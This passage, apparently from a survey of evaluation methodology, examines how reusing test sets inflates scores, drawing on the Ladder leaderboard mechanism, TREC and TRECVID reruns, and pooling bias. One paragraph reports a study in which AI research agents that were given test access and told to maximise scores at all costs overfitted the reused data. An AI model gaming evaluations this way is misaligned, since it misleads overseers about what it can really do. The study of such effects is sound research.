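The team can't tell that its second submission was better than its third. A majority-vote attacker needs that kind of information, but most submissions here provide none. With a step of one point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many systems the team submits.

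Blum and Hardt prove that, after k submissions to a test set of n items, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). This limit is loose, but it grows little with reuse. With 50,000 items, a step of four points and a 5% risk, it is about 9 points after 100 submissions and about 11 after a million. They also show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of the square root of ln(k)/n in the worst case.

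For practical use, they suggest a version that sets its own step size. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two systems. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, this version showed only a small bias, while the ordinary method of Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, gave a badly inflated score.

They then used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. In the final top ten, only the sixth- and eighth-place teams swapped places. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so this result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but doesn't show that it was needed.

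A team that makes many small but real improvements may wait a long time for any credit. The Ladder is also weaker against someone who uses several accounts, because each gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. An evaluator using the Ladder therefore has to know who the participants are. Kaggle relied mainly on a cruder protection, a limit on how often teams could submit.

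The Ladder and the reusable holdout both depend on the evaluator withholding the answers, so neither can protect a test collection that NIST has released. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets for a series of contests and using each one as development data after its round. TREC's yearly change of topics has much the same effect.

### Why the damage may be smaller

Most researchers have never used either remedy, yet their tests seem to stay reliable for longer than the worst case would suggest. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation. If researchers react only when a new system clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller changes in score, they are in effect applying the Ladder themselves.

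In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a strict version of this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. After each attempt, the agent was told only whether it had beaten its own best result. Across eight datasets, agents with this one bit of feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

Because the agent gets so little feedback, the error is also easy to bound. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts and sets a new best score at most seven times, counting the first attempt. There are about 14 million ways to place the six later improvements among the other 49 attempts. The agent's final system depends on the test only through that pattern, so the union bound applies as if the developer had fixed 14 million systems in advance. With 5,000 items, the margin is 2.4 points for the first system and 4.7 for the seventh. This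 guarantee is far better than the original Ladder's, and an evaluator could easily adopt it.

Bertran and colleagues also asked how much information about the test a successful system contains. They had a language model compress each agent's strategy into a note of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), then gave the note to a new agent that had the training data but had never received feedback from the test. The new agents largely matched the original results, so the first agents had learned mostly general advice. However, when the researchers gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score on the reused data was more than 10% better than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. New agents could not reproduce those gains from a short note.

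Reuse also does less damage when the systems being compared are similar. Suppose two systems are equally good, and only one of them is right on 38% of 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.9 points. If that share is only 15%, the standard error falls to 1.2 points, because items that both systems get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. With 50,000 images, the ordinary union bound can guarantee that the scores of up to about 257,000 models are all accurate to within one percentage point. Allowing for the similarity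 between models raised that number about fourfold.

That calculation covers models fixed in advance. For adaptive choices, Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can slow the growth of the error, but only if all the models a developer might have tried, under any sequence of scores, are similar. The similarity of 66 published models doesn't establish that. Similarity also protects comparisons between models more than it protects their absolute scores. If the same images are easy for every model, a test set that happens to include more of them raises all the scores together and leaves the ranking intact.

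The number of possible answers matters too. The majority-vote attack works well on yes-or-no questions because a random guess is right half the time, so every score carries information about many answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that with m possible answers, an attacker needs on the order of m times as many submissions to achieve the same false gain. (*Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how the largest possible gain depends on the numbers of answers, submissions and items.)

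Having many possible labels gives a test some protection against these attacks. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and the best attack that Feldman and colleagues found gained about 3% after 5,000 submissions on its 50,000 images. On the same number of yes-or-no questions, the majority vote would gain about seven points. The comparison is rough, since the ImageNet attack started from a model that was already right about 75% of the time and had less to gain. The attack also avoided part of the protection by considering only the model's two most likely labels for each image. A multiple-choice exam with four options has little of this protection.

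These explanations can all be true at once, and direct experiments are consistent with them. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and found that choosing settings on the test set inflated scores, though mostly by less than the ordinary variation between runs.

### Tests that report many scores

The Ladder explanation assumes there is one score to beat. Many AI benchmarks report a separate score for each task, and users weight the tasks differently. Suppose system A gets 90% on the first task and 10% on the second, then B gets 60% on both, and then C gets 10% and 90%. On the plain average, only B sets a new record. But for a user who cares only about the second task, both B and C do. With more tasks, there are more ways to set a record, so more submissions produce feedback that a developer can exploit.

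Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how many test items are needed when submissions are scored on several criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, the number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k, as it does with a single score. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to ln(k), the number of items must grow with the square root of k, so a hundred times as many submissions would require ten times as many items.

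They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined these systems by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw the task scores of any system that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

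| What the attacker saw | Gap between reused and fresh items (90th percentile) | Trials in which the attacker ranked first only on the reused items |
|---|---|---|
| New overall records | 4.1 points | 49% |
| Task scores | 8.4 points | 95% |

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than any group gets in a TREC round. But researchers using a released TREC collection can make unlimited runs and see a separate score for every topic. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

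## What repeated use of TREC topics has shown

The attacks and simulations described so far show how much reuse can inflate a score, but not how much it does in ordinary research. To measure that, an evaluator would take systems tuned on old topics, run them on new topics of the same difficulty, and see how far the scores fell. TREC never set out to run this experiment, but NIST and some participants have run the same systems on old and new topics, or several years' systems on the same topics, mostly for other reasons. Their results partly answer the question.

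### Old and new topics in the Robust track

NIST began the Robust track in 2003 because a good average can hide searches that fail completely. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2003 Robust Retrieval Track*, says it aimed to make retrieval more consistent, focusing on topics where systems do badly. Half of the 100 topics in the 2003 test were reused. NIST had picked these because most systems had scored poorly on them the first time, although at least one had done well. Scores on them stayed low in 2003, but the low scores are not evidence for or against overfitting, because NIST had chosen these topics for their difficulty.

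The 2004 test is more useful. *The Thirteenth Text REtrieval Conference, TREC 2004*, by Voorhees and Buckland, reports that 14 groups ran their systems on 200 old topics and 49 new ones. NIST wrote 50 new topics, but one turned out to have no relevant documents. The old topics came from the 1997, 1998, 1999 and 2003 rounds. All 249 topics used the same collection of newspaper articles and government documents.

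The judgments for the old topics were public, and some groups had been developing systems with them for years. NIST could not control that, so its *TREC 2004 Robust Track Guidelines* (2004) let groups train on the old topics however they liked. The only restriction was that a system could not use the judgments while producing its final results, for instance by searching for documents similar to one that an assessor had accepted.

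Scores were higher on the new topics than on the old ones, the opposite of what one might expect from heavy overfitting. In NIST's *Robust track results*, a run from Queens College in New York, pircRB04t4, has a mean average precision of 0.313 on the old topics and 0.402 on the new ones.

This does not rule out overfitting, because the two sets of topics were not equally hard. The gap between the two scores equals the difference in difficulty minus whatever overfitting added to the old score. A gap of 0.089 would appear if the new topics were easier by 0.089 and there was no overfitting, or if they were easier by 0.139 and overfitting had added 0.050 to the old score.

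The old and new topic sets differed in ways that affect the score. The old topics averaged 77 known relevant documents each, and the new ones averaged 42. A system that returns 1,000 documents per topic has a better chance of finding all the relevant ones when there are fewer of them. The Queens College run found 69% of the known relevant documents for the old topics and 86% for the new ones. Systems built in 2004 also retrieved some documents for the old topics that nobody had judged, which lowers their scores on those topics.

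The direction of the gap can depend on the measure. Voorhees and Buckland list the best run from each of the ten leading groups that used only the topics' short titles. All ten runs had higher mean average precision on the new topics than on the old ones, but nine had lower precision at rank 10. Filling the first ten places is harder when a topic has fewer relevant documents, so this difference is not good evidence that the groups had overfitted one measure and not the other.

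Chance could also explain many of the gaps. If average precision varies from topic to topic with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error on the difference between a system's scores on 200 topics and on 49 others is about 0.06, which is larger than those gaps. All the runs moved in the same direction, but this is weak evidence against chance because they all used the same 49 new topics. If those topics happened to be easy, they were probably easy for every system.

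### What the gap looks like across systems

Voorhees and Buckland give one list for runs that used only the title of each topic and another for runs that used only its one-sentence description. Nine groups are in both lists, and the table shows their mean average precision.

| Group | Title, old topics | Title, new topics | Gap | Description, old topics | Description, new topics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
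| Queens College | 0.317 | 0.401 | 0.084 | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.091 |
| Fondazione Ugo Bordoni | 0.298 | 0.351 | 0.053 | 0.309 | 0.382 | 0.073 |
| Glasgow | 0.296 | 0.322 | 0.026 | 0.286 | 0.374 | 0.088 |
| Virginia Tech | 0.278 | 0.299 | 0.021 | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.057 |
| Hummingbird | 0.272 | 0.298 | 0.026 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| IBM Haifa | 0.255 | 0.271 | 0.016 | 0.266 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| Sabir Research | 0.244 | 0.290 | 0.046 | 0.243 | 0.342 | 0.099 |
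| Johns Hopkins | 0.239 | 0.270 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Hong Kong Polytechnic | 0.225 | 0.255 | 0.030 | 0.185 | 0.234 | 0.049 |

Every group had a larger gap with descriptions than with titles, and the averages were 0.065 and 0.037. A group's two runs usually share most of their software and tuning history, so overfitting is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. More likely, the descriptions NIST wrote in 2004 happened to contain more useful search words than the old ones. If so, topic wording alone can change the gap by about 0.03, which is as large as many improvements reported in research papers.

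Weak systems can also have small gaps, because a system that finds few relevant documents gets little benefit from easier topics. One poor run in NIST's results, mpi04r04, scored 0.135 on the old topics and 0.142 on the new ones. This small gap is not evidence that its makers had overfitted the old topics.

Rankings give a better test, because an easier set of topics raises every group's score. A group that had fitted its system closely to the old topics, when its rivals had not, would drop in the ranking on the new ones. The ten title runs form 45 pairs, and only two of them changed order between the old and new topics. Among the ten description runs, five of the 45 pairs did. The biggest move was Sabir Research's rise from eighth place to fourth on descriptions. Queens College ranked first on both the old and new topics, for titles and for descriptions.

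So it is unlikely that any of these groups owed much of its position to overfitting. The comparison can't detect overfitting that all of them shared, because the ranking would be the same if every group's old scores were too high by 0.03. Some shared overfitting is plausible, since groups read each other's papers and adopt methods that worked on the old topics.

The track lacked a control, such as a system from 1996, before any of the 249 topics existed. The gap between that system's scores on the reused and new topics would have roughly measured how much the two sets differed in difficulty, though a weak old system might also respond differently to easy topics.

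The track's overviews discuss failed searches and draw no conclusion about overfitting. In 2003, Voorhees found that tuning systems for the best average score mostly improved results on topics where the systems already did well, sometimes at the expense of the worst ones. In 2004, the 50 difficult topics remained difficult, with scores about half as high as those on the full set. Those topics and their judgments had been public since the late 1990s, and the track had made improving on them a goal. Groups evidently hadn't found a way to tune for them specifically, though they may still have overfitted more general settings.

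Developers neglect difficult topics partly because systems are scored by the ordinary average. If a system's score doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 on one topic and falls from 0.40 to 0.38 on another, the average stays at 0.21, although the searcher with the first topic has gained a lot and the searcher with the second has lost little. NIST therefore introduced a version based on the geometric mean, which in this example rises from 0.089 to 0.123. Developers who reuse a test with a single main score have a reason to make improvements wherever they are easiest, which can leave some searchers with poor results even if none of the gain comes from overfitting.

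### Fixed topics for video search

Unlike the Robust track, which compared systems from one year on two sets of topics, NIST's video evaluation, TRECVID, has compared systems from several years on the same set. TRECVID began in 2001 and became part of TREC again in 2024. In its search task, a system gets a written query, such as "a man wearing a checked shirt", and returns up to 1,000 short clips that match it.

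In 2019, NIST gave participants 20 topics that would stay the same for three years, in addition to each year's new ones. Awad, Butt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Multiple Video Understanding and Retrieval Tasks at TRECVID 2021* that groups submitted results on these topics in 2019, but NIST held the results unscored. In 2020 it judged ten of the topics and scored both years' results on them. In 2021 it judged the other ten and scored all three years' results on those. NIST repeated the arrangement with 20 different topics and a new video collection from 2022 to 2024.

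Fourteen teams took part in the first cycle. Every team that entered in all three years had its best result in 2021, and most of the teams that entered twice did better the second time. TRECVID ran a similar three-year test in which systems searched the BBC soap opera *EastEnders* for a particular character doing a particular thing, such as holding a phone. All the teams that entered that test in more than one year also improved.

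*TRECVID 2024* (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) gives scores by team and year for the second cycle. The scores are estimates of average precision because NIST's assessors judge only a sample of the lower-ranked clips. The table shows the best fully automatic run from each team that entered more than once.

| Team | First ten topics (scored from 2023): 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Last ten topics (scored in 2024): 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
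|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NII-UIT | – | 0.152 | 0.371 | – | 0.161 | 0.482 |
| Waseda-Meisei-SoftBank | 0.256 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.278 | 0.335 | 0.417 |
| CERTH | 0.191 | 0.216 | 0.268 | 0.239 | 0.278 | 0.389 |
| VIREO | 0.137 | 0.171 | 0.217 | 0.177 | 0.215 | 0.343 |
| RUCMM | 0.237 | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.305 |

On the last ten topics, VIREO's score nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, CERTH's rose by 63% and that of the Waseda team by 50%. NII-UIT's tripled in a single year. RUCMM gained 11% over the two years and slipped a little in the second. (Awad and colleagues report smaller percentages, which match the gain since 2023 divided by the 2024 score.)

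With only ten topics, the small changes mean little. If the difference between two of a team's systems has a standard deviation of 0.1 across topics, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 0.06. RUCMM's changes are within that margin, while the other three teams' two-year gains on the last ten topics are more than twice the margin.

### Progress or tuning to known queries

Because the topics stayed the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gains. For the last ten topics, NIST also judged the runs from all three years together, so the newer systems had no advantage in which clips the assessors watched. Since nobody had official scores on those topics before 2024, no team could have tried many changes and kept the ones that raised its score.

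Teams could still read the queries. A developer who knew that a checked shirt would come up three years in a row could collect pictures of checked shirts, or look at the system's results and adjust the system until they seemed right. TRECVID's rules had categories for systems trained on data that developers had collected using the text of the queries. No team entered a run in those categories in 2021 or in 2024. That is mildly reassuring, but the teams described their own training data, and a developer can look at results without reporting it.

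In 2023, teams received scores on the first ten topics but not on the last ten. If they had used those scores to tune their 2024 systems, their results on the first ten should have improved more than before, relative to the last ten. The table shows the average gain for the four teams that entered every year.

| Period | Gain on first ten topics | Gain on last ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023, with no scores for either set | 0.028 | 0.043 |
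| 2023 to 2024, with scores for the first ten only | 0.041 | 0.079 |

The gain on the first ten topics was about two-thirds of the gain on the last ten before the scores came out, and about half afterwards, so there is no sign that the scores helped. This check is weak because it covers only four teams and ten topics in each group. NIST also scored the 2024 runs on the first ten topics with judgments from 2023, so good clips that only the newer systems found may have earned no credit.

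If the gains had come from preparing for known queries, the same systems should have done worse on the 20 topics that were new in 2024 than on the reused ones, unless the new topics were easier.

| Team | 20 fixed topics, 2024 | 20 new topics, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NII-UIT | 0.427 | 0.425 |
| Waseda-Meisei-SoftBank | 0.384 | 0.417 |
| CERTH | 0.329 | 0.360 |
| VIREO | 0.280 | 0.275 |
| RUCMM | 0.283 | 0.271 |

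The average score is 0.340 on the fixed topics and 0.350 on the new ones, and the teams rank in almost the same order on both. NIST did not match the two sets for difficulty, so these results can't rule out a modest amount of tuning to the fixed topics. But NII-UIT, which rose from about 0.16 to 0.43 on the fixed topics, also scored 0.425 on queries it had never seen, so preparing for the fixed topics is very unlikely to explain its rise. Most of the improvement therefore appears to have carried over to other queries.

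A likely cause is that most of the 2024 systems relied on large pretrained models that connect images with text. The training data for these models may include test videos, because it contains material from the web and the test videos came from Vimeo, a public video-sharing site. Testing with new queries on the same videos wouldn't reveal this contamination.

The same comparison can give the opposite result, as it did in a companion task, TRECVID's captioning task. A system writes one sentence about a short video, and NIST compares it with captions written by people. NIST kept 300 videos fixed from 2021 and withheld their captions. The team RUC AIM3's score on these videos rose from 0.651 in 2021 to 0.933 in 2024 on CIDEr, a common measure of similarity to human captions. But the four teams with 2024 scores on both sets scored 8% to 16% higher on the fixed videos than on the new ones.

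Overfitting would produce this pattern, but there is a simpler explanation. The fixed videos came from the same part of the Vimeo collection as many of the videos that NIST had released for training, while the 2024 test videos came from a different part. For a system trained on that material, the fixed videos would be more like the training data than the 2024 videos were, even if its developers had never thought about the fixed videos. An evaluator could have separated the two explanations by setting aside a second group of videos in 2021 and showing it to participants for the first time in 2024.

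### Every system on every year's topics

Cornell University's group came closer to that design in the 1990s. It developed SMART, a retrieval system that Salton had started, and entered it in TREC's main search task every year from 1992 to 1999. According to Voorhees, the group kept a frozen copy of each year's system and, after every round, ran all the copies on all the topic sets. Eight systems run on eight topic sets give 64 results.

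On every set, the later versions scored about twice as high as the earliest. This is strong evidence of real progress because of when the group froze the systems. The 1992 system predated the 1999 topics, and the 1999 version was frozen for that year's blind test, before the judgments existed. Neither could have been overfitted to those topics, and both were scored on the same topics with the same judgments, so the doubling on that set can't be the result of easier topics or repeated tuning on the test.

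The older topics are a less reliable test because the developers had had the 1992 judgments for years by 1999, so the newest system's lead on that set might include some overfitting. If overfitting had accounted for much of SMART's apparent progress, the gain should have been much bigger on the old topics than on the latest ones. Scores roughly doubled on every set, which doesn't suggest such a gap, but that figure is too coarse to rule out a difference of several percent.

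One possible bias is that assessors had judged the top documents retrieved by the version that entered each year, but not necessarily those retrieved by earlier versions. Zobel's results for the same period suggest that this kind of advantage was a few percent at most, which is too small to explain a doubling.

SMART was only one system, and its own developers did the reruns. Voorhees argues that it fairly represents the field because its results tracked those of other systems in each round. Some of the early gains probably came from fixing the problems of scale that most groups had in 1992. The progress was still real, but it is no reason to expect a mature system to double its score in the same time.

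The reruns took little work compared with building new collections, since they needed computer time but no further judgments. Anyone who keeps working copies of old systems can rerun them whenever there are new topics. This is harder with a system that depends on a commercial model or website, because the company may change it or switch it off.

### Published research on released topics

TREC's limit on attempts doesn't apply to researchers who use a collection after its release, so overfitting ought to be worse in the published literature than in TREC itself.

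In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues gathered results on several TREC collections from a decade of papers at two leading conferences. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant. But there was little sign that scores on each collection had risen over the years, as they would have if the improvements had built on one another. Only a handful of experiments beat the best automatic run from the original TREC round.

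The reason was mostly weak baselines. A baseline is the existing method that a researcher compares a new one with, and many in these papers scored below the median system of the original round. For example, a paper might report that a new method raised mean average precision on the 2004 Robust track topics from 0.22 to 0.25, a gain of 14%. But Queens College had already reached 0.333 in 2004, using only the topics' titles.

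A weak baseline is a different fault from overfitting. The gain from 0.22 to 0.25 may be real and show up again on fresh topics, but it doesn't help anyone who already has a better system, because that system may already do what the new method does. For example, adding related words to a query helps a simple search engine a lot but does little for one that already adds them. A gain due to overfitting disappears on fresh topics no matter how good the baseline was. Rerunning the same systems on new topics can therefore reveal overfitting, but finding a weak baseline requires comparison with a stronger system on the same topics.

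The best scores stayed flat over ten years of reuse, so overfitting had not steadily inflated them. If researchers had been collectively fitting their methods to these collections, each building on the last paper's settings, the best scores should have risen even without real progress. Individual papers may still have overfitted, since a researcher who needs to beat only a weak baseline can do so partly by luck, without getting near the record.

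In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in papers that used the 2004 Robust collection, usually called Robust04. Results showed no upward trend, and the best one was about ten years old. None of the recent neural network methods came close to it.

They then tested the baseline explanation directly by applying each of five neural methods to the results of a strong conventional system, to see whether it could improve the ranking. One of the five gave a significant improvement. The published gains of the other four may have depended on comparisons with weaker baselines.

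The advice about baselines is still sound, but the conclusion about neural methods did not last long. Jimmy Lin, one of the four authors and a prominent sceptic, published *The Neural Hype, Justified!* later in 2019. By then, methods built on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on large amounts of text, had clearly improved results on collections of this kind.

Carterette (2015), in *The Best Published Result is Random*, deals with overfitting more directly. When many researchers test many systems on one popular collection, the system with the highest published score was probably lucky as well as good. He argues that the best known result on a collection could be as much as 20% above that system's true level, and that systems with lower published scores may be better. At the full 20%, a system with a record score of 0.36 would have a true level of 0.30.

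The 20% is an estimate of what chance could produce. Carterette did not measure it by running record-holders on new topics, so it shouldn't be treated as a typical amount of overfitting. In the 2004 Robust track, Queens College also came first on the 49 new topics, which is some evidence against a large effect for the best runs. The many later papers on Robust04 were not checked this way.

His argument also makes the flat trend harder to interpret. A record set partly by luck is hard to beat, so a better method might not exceed it. Real progress of 10% could go unnoticed if the record is 15% too high. The lack of new records is therefore better evidence that the published gains did not accumulate than that nobody had built a better system.

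Researchers who train a model on Robust04 often use cross-validation. They divide the topics into, say, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat this until every group has been used for testing. No model is then scored on a topic whose judgments it was trained on. But if the researcher looks at the overall result, changes the design and runs all five rounds again, every topic has influenced the design. A researcher who does this fifty times has made fifty attempts on the test set, even if each attempt carefully separates training from testing.

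The organisers of TREC's deep learning track, which ran from 2019 to 2023, advise researchers not to iterate on its test sets, but to make development choices on other data and use the test topics only for the final evaluation. The track makes this fairly easy because it had a large set of training queries and new test topics every year. A team can develop its system on the training data, check it on an early year's topics, and save a later year's topics for the final evaluation.

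The advice relies on researchers' restraint, because readers cannot tell from a published score whether it came from the first run on the test topics or the fiftieth.

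## Whether old judgments can score new systems

A new system can get a misleading score on an old collection even if a researcher runs it only once, with no tuning, because it gets no credit for relevant documents that no assessor has read. Zobel could check the size of this effect only with 1990s systems. NIST later got better tests of the effect from an unusual run in 2005 and from neural search systems in 2021.

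### A pool full of title words

For its 2005 round, NIST reused 50 topics that systems had found difficult, this time with the AQUAINT collection of about a million newswire articles. The original collection was about half that size. NIST expected good judgments because 50 varied runs contributed to the pool, many of them produced with human help. But with so many runs, it could judge only the top 55 documents from each instead of the usual 100.

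In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) found a flaw through one unusual run from Buckley's company, Sabir Research. Most systems start from the words of the topic, but Sabir's took the 250 most common terms in the old documents that assessors had accepted for that topic, then adjusted the terms' weights to get the best score on the old collection. The resulting queries had a mean average precision of 0.90 on the old documents but only 0.27 on the new articles, which was slightly above the median run. The articles and assessors had also changed, but a drop that large suggests much of the fit to the old judgments did not carry over.

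Although this run was mediocre, 405 of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pool were relevant ones that no other run had contributed, a higher proportion than for any other run on TREC's main collections. If Sabir had not contributed to the pool, its run would have scored 0.202 instead of 0.266, a loss of almost a quarter. The next-largest loss for any run was 12%.

The other systems had mostly ranked documents containing the topic's title words first. This is a sensible way to search, but a larger collection has more such documents, and they can fill all 55 places. For the topic on black bear attacks, an article about a hiker mauled by "a mother protecting her cubs" might rank 40th in a small collection but 80th in a large one, where no assessor would read it.

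To test this explanation, Buckley and his co-authors calculated how often the title words appeared in the relevant documents for each topic. On average, a title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT and 59% of those in the old collection. The figure was higher in AQUAINT for 48 of the 50 topics. The average was 53% in the documents that only Sabir had found.

The problem is probably worse in the collections from TREC's Terabyte track, which had 25 million web pages. A title word appeared in about 89% of their known relevant documents. The leave-out-uniques test still gave an average change of only 3.9% for the 2005 Terabyte collection, because most of its runs had searched with the title words and so missed the same documents. Buckley and colleagues call their evidence for bias in these collections circumstantial. In the 2006 round, assessors also judged a random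 sample of further documents, and NIST reports that the systems ranked somewhat differently on this sample than on the pool.

Comparisons between runs that contributed to a biased pool should still be fair. A new method that beats those runs does so despite the bias against it, so published improvements are also mostly valid. The bias does more harm when a new method is better but doesn't score higher. For example, a researcher might abandon a system that searches by meaning because it gets no credit for relevant documents that lack the title words.

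### Neural systems on a 1999 collection

Neural search systems raised this worry because they can match a query about cars to a document that mentions only automobiles. Yilmaz and colleagues warned in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) that most collections predate such systems. TREC's deep learning track had already begun to include neural runs in its pools, as Craswell, Mitra and colleagues explain in *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020).

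Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested whether old judgments can score new systems, using TREC's main collection from 1999. The collection has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, and assessors had originally judged the top 100 documents from 71 runs. The researchers ran three neural systems and two conventional ones. They pooled the top 50 documents from these five runs and from 52 of the 1999 runs that NIST had left out of the original pool. Assessors then read the 3,842 pooled documents that nobody had judged before. They could look at the old judgments to see how the first assessor had understood each topic, but did not know which system had found which document.

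Only 158 of the 3,842 documents were relevant, and 18 topics gained no relevant documents. No run had found more than 23 of the 158, or about one for every two topics. The scores changed little when the researchers added the new judgments, as the table shows. The ranks are out of 134 runs.

| Run | Score with 1999 judgments | Rank | Score with added judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run with human help, 1999 | 0.469 | 1 | 0.459 | 1 |
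| Best automatic run, 1999 | 0.330 | 11 | 0.326 | 11 |
| Conventional search with added query words | 0.275 | 50 | 0.272 | 50 |
| Neural reranker (monoBERT) | 0.273 | 52 | 0.272 | 51 |
| Conventional search (BM25) | 0.252 | 76 | 0.250 | 74 |
| Neural term weighting (uniCOIL) | 0.234 | 85 | 0.233 | 84 |
| Neural vector search (TCT-ColBERT) | 0.221 | 96 | 0.220 | 96 |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.993. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, so this tau means that about 30 pairs changed order. For precision at rank 10, about four pairs changed order.

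This is good evidence that the 1999 collection gave these systems fair scores, but the systems were not very good. The researchers had trained the neural models on web search data and used them on news articles without adapting them, and two of the three did worse than ordinary keyword search. Better versions might have found more unjudged documents. Voorhees and colleagues accept this but think it unlikely to matter much, because a system's score would be seriously wrong only if it found many new relevant documents and ranked them above most of the known ones.

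The researchers also asked whether neural systems could have replaced the people who helped with some of the 1999 runs. Of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original judgments, 1,131 came only from runs with human help. The researchers removed these, then pooled the top 100 documents from the new runs and from the automatic runs that NIST had left out in 1999. This recovered fewer than 100 of the 1,131. Even so, the ranking of the runs barely changed, with a tau of 0.98. A collection can therefore lack about a fifth of its known relevant documents and still rank existing systems almost correctly. It would be less fair to a future system that ranked the missing documents highly.

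The 1999 and 2005 collections probably gave opposite results because assessors searched the first more thoroughly. They judged about 1,740 documents per topic in 1999, but only 756 per topic in the 2005 collection, AQUAINT, which had twice as many documents. Voorhees and colleagues limit their claim to the 1999 collection and others built in a similar way. They also concede that building deep pools from excellent runs is not very practical for someone with a larger collection and the same budget.

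### Too many good documents

To reduce the number of judgments needed, assessors in the deep learning track first read the top ten documents from each run. A program trained on their decisions then predicted which unread documents were most likely to be relevant, and assessors read those next. They stopped when they found few new relevant documents or the money ran out.

Using old judgments to score new systems worked in 2019 and 2020. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *TREC Deep Learning Track*, simulated the 2019 evaluation with each team absent in turn. Over 120 trials, most runs kept nearly the same rank. But the simulation counted documents that assessors hadn't read as not relevant, so it could not detect relevant documents that the whole process had missed.

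In 2021, the organisers enlarged the collection from 3.2 million to 11.9 million web documents while the budget for judgments stayed about the same, and the method failed. In *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, a talk about her career in evaluation, Voorhees reports that more than half of the judged documents were relevant for 40 of the 57 topics. Assessors were evidently still finding relevant documents at a high rate when they stopped. NIST later paid for 9,255 judgments beyond the original 13,058, and for some topics the share of judged documents that were relevant went up.

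Having too many relevant documents damages a test in two ways. Suppose a topic has 600 relevant documents and assessors have found 150 of them. Any decent system can fill its top ten with relevant documents, so precision at rank 10 is 1 for every such system. Measures that cover more of the ranking can still separate the systems, but they are unreliable because assessors have missed three-quarters of the relevant documents.

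Scores from 2021 show the first of these problems. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first result is relevant, 1/2 if the first relevant result is second, and so on. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) lists one document run whose reciprocal rank averaged exactly 1 over all topics and several others above 0.97. The track's passage task was less saturated, with a best score of 0.87. One likely reason is that a document counted as relevant if it had any useful information, while a passage had to give some answer to the question.

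Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022), in *Too many Relevants*, conclude that the 2021 collection is not reusable, and that measures based on recall are unreliable even for the runs that helped build it. The usual checks on a collection's quality also fail, because they depend on systems' scores. As a provisional remedy, Voorhees and colleagues suggest ensuring that "relevant" describes the documents a system should rank first. A stricter definition would leave fewer documents to find and make the top ranks harder to fill with relevant documents.

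Other ways to reduce the number of judgments can introduce their own bias. In a 2017 track, NIST tried a method that keeps taking documents from whichever run has recently produced relevant ones. Voorhees describes a topic with 324 relevant documents, where one run had 98 of them in its top 100. The budget was about 300 judgments per topic, and about a third of the relevant documents the method found came from that run, which left fewer judgments for the other runs.

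Organisers can also carry old judgments over to a new collection. When the track did this in 2021, it unexpectedly created a risk that systems trained on the judgments would learn to prefer old pages. The judgments came from an earlier project in which paid workers had marked web passages that answered real search queries. After the collection grew, only pages from the old version could have a positive label, and these made up about 22% of the new one.

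Some preference for the old pages was reasonable, because Microsoft had originally chosen them with the queries in mind. But in some runs, about 72% of the top ten results were old pages. Those runs did better when the organisers scored them with the old labels than with NIST's fresh judgments. The run with the highest score on the old labels ranked only 15th on NIST's main measure. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.43, and it rose to 0.56 when the organisers left the new pages out of both. Runs could therefore score higher on the old labels by strongly favouring old pages, which would not help anyone searching the new collection.

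Fresh assessors may also be needed because years of development on one collection could have fitted search systems to the opinions of its assessors. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* raises this possibility and counts 32 citations of the 2019 deep learning track at just two conferences in 2024.

### Scoring a written answer

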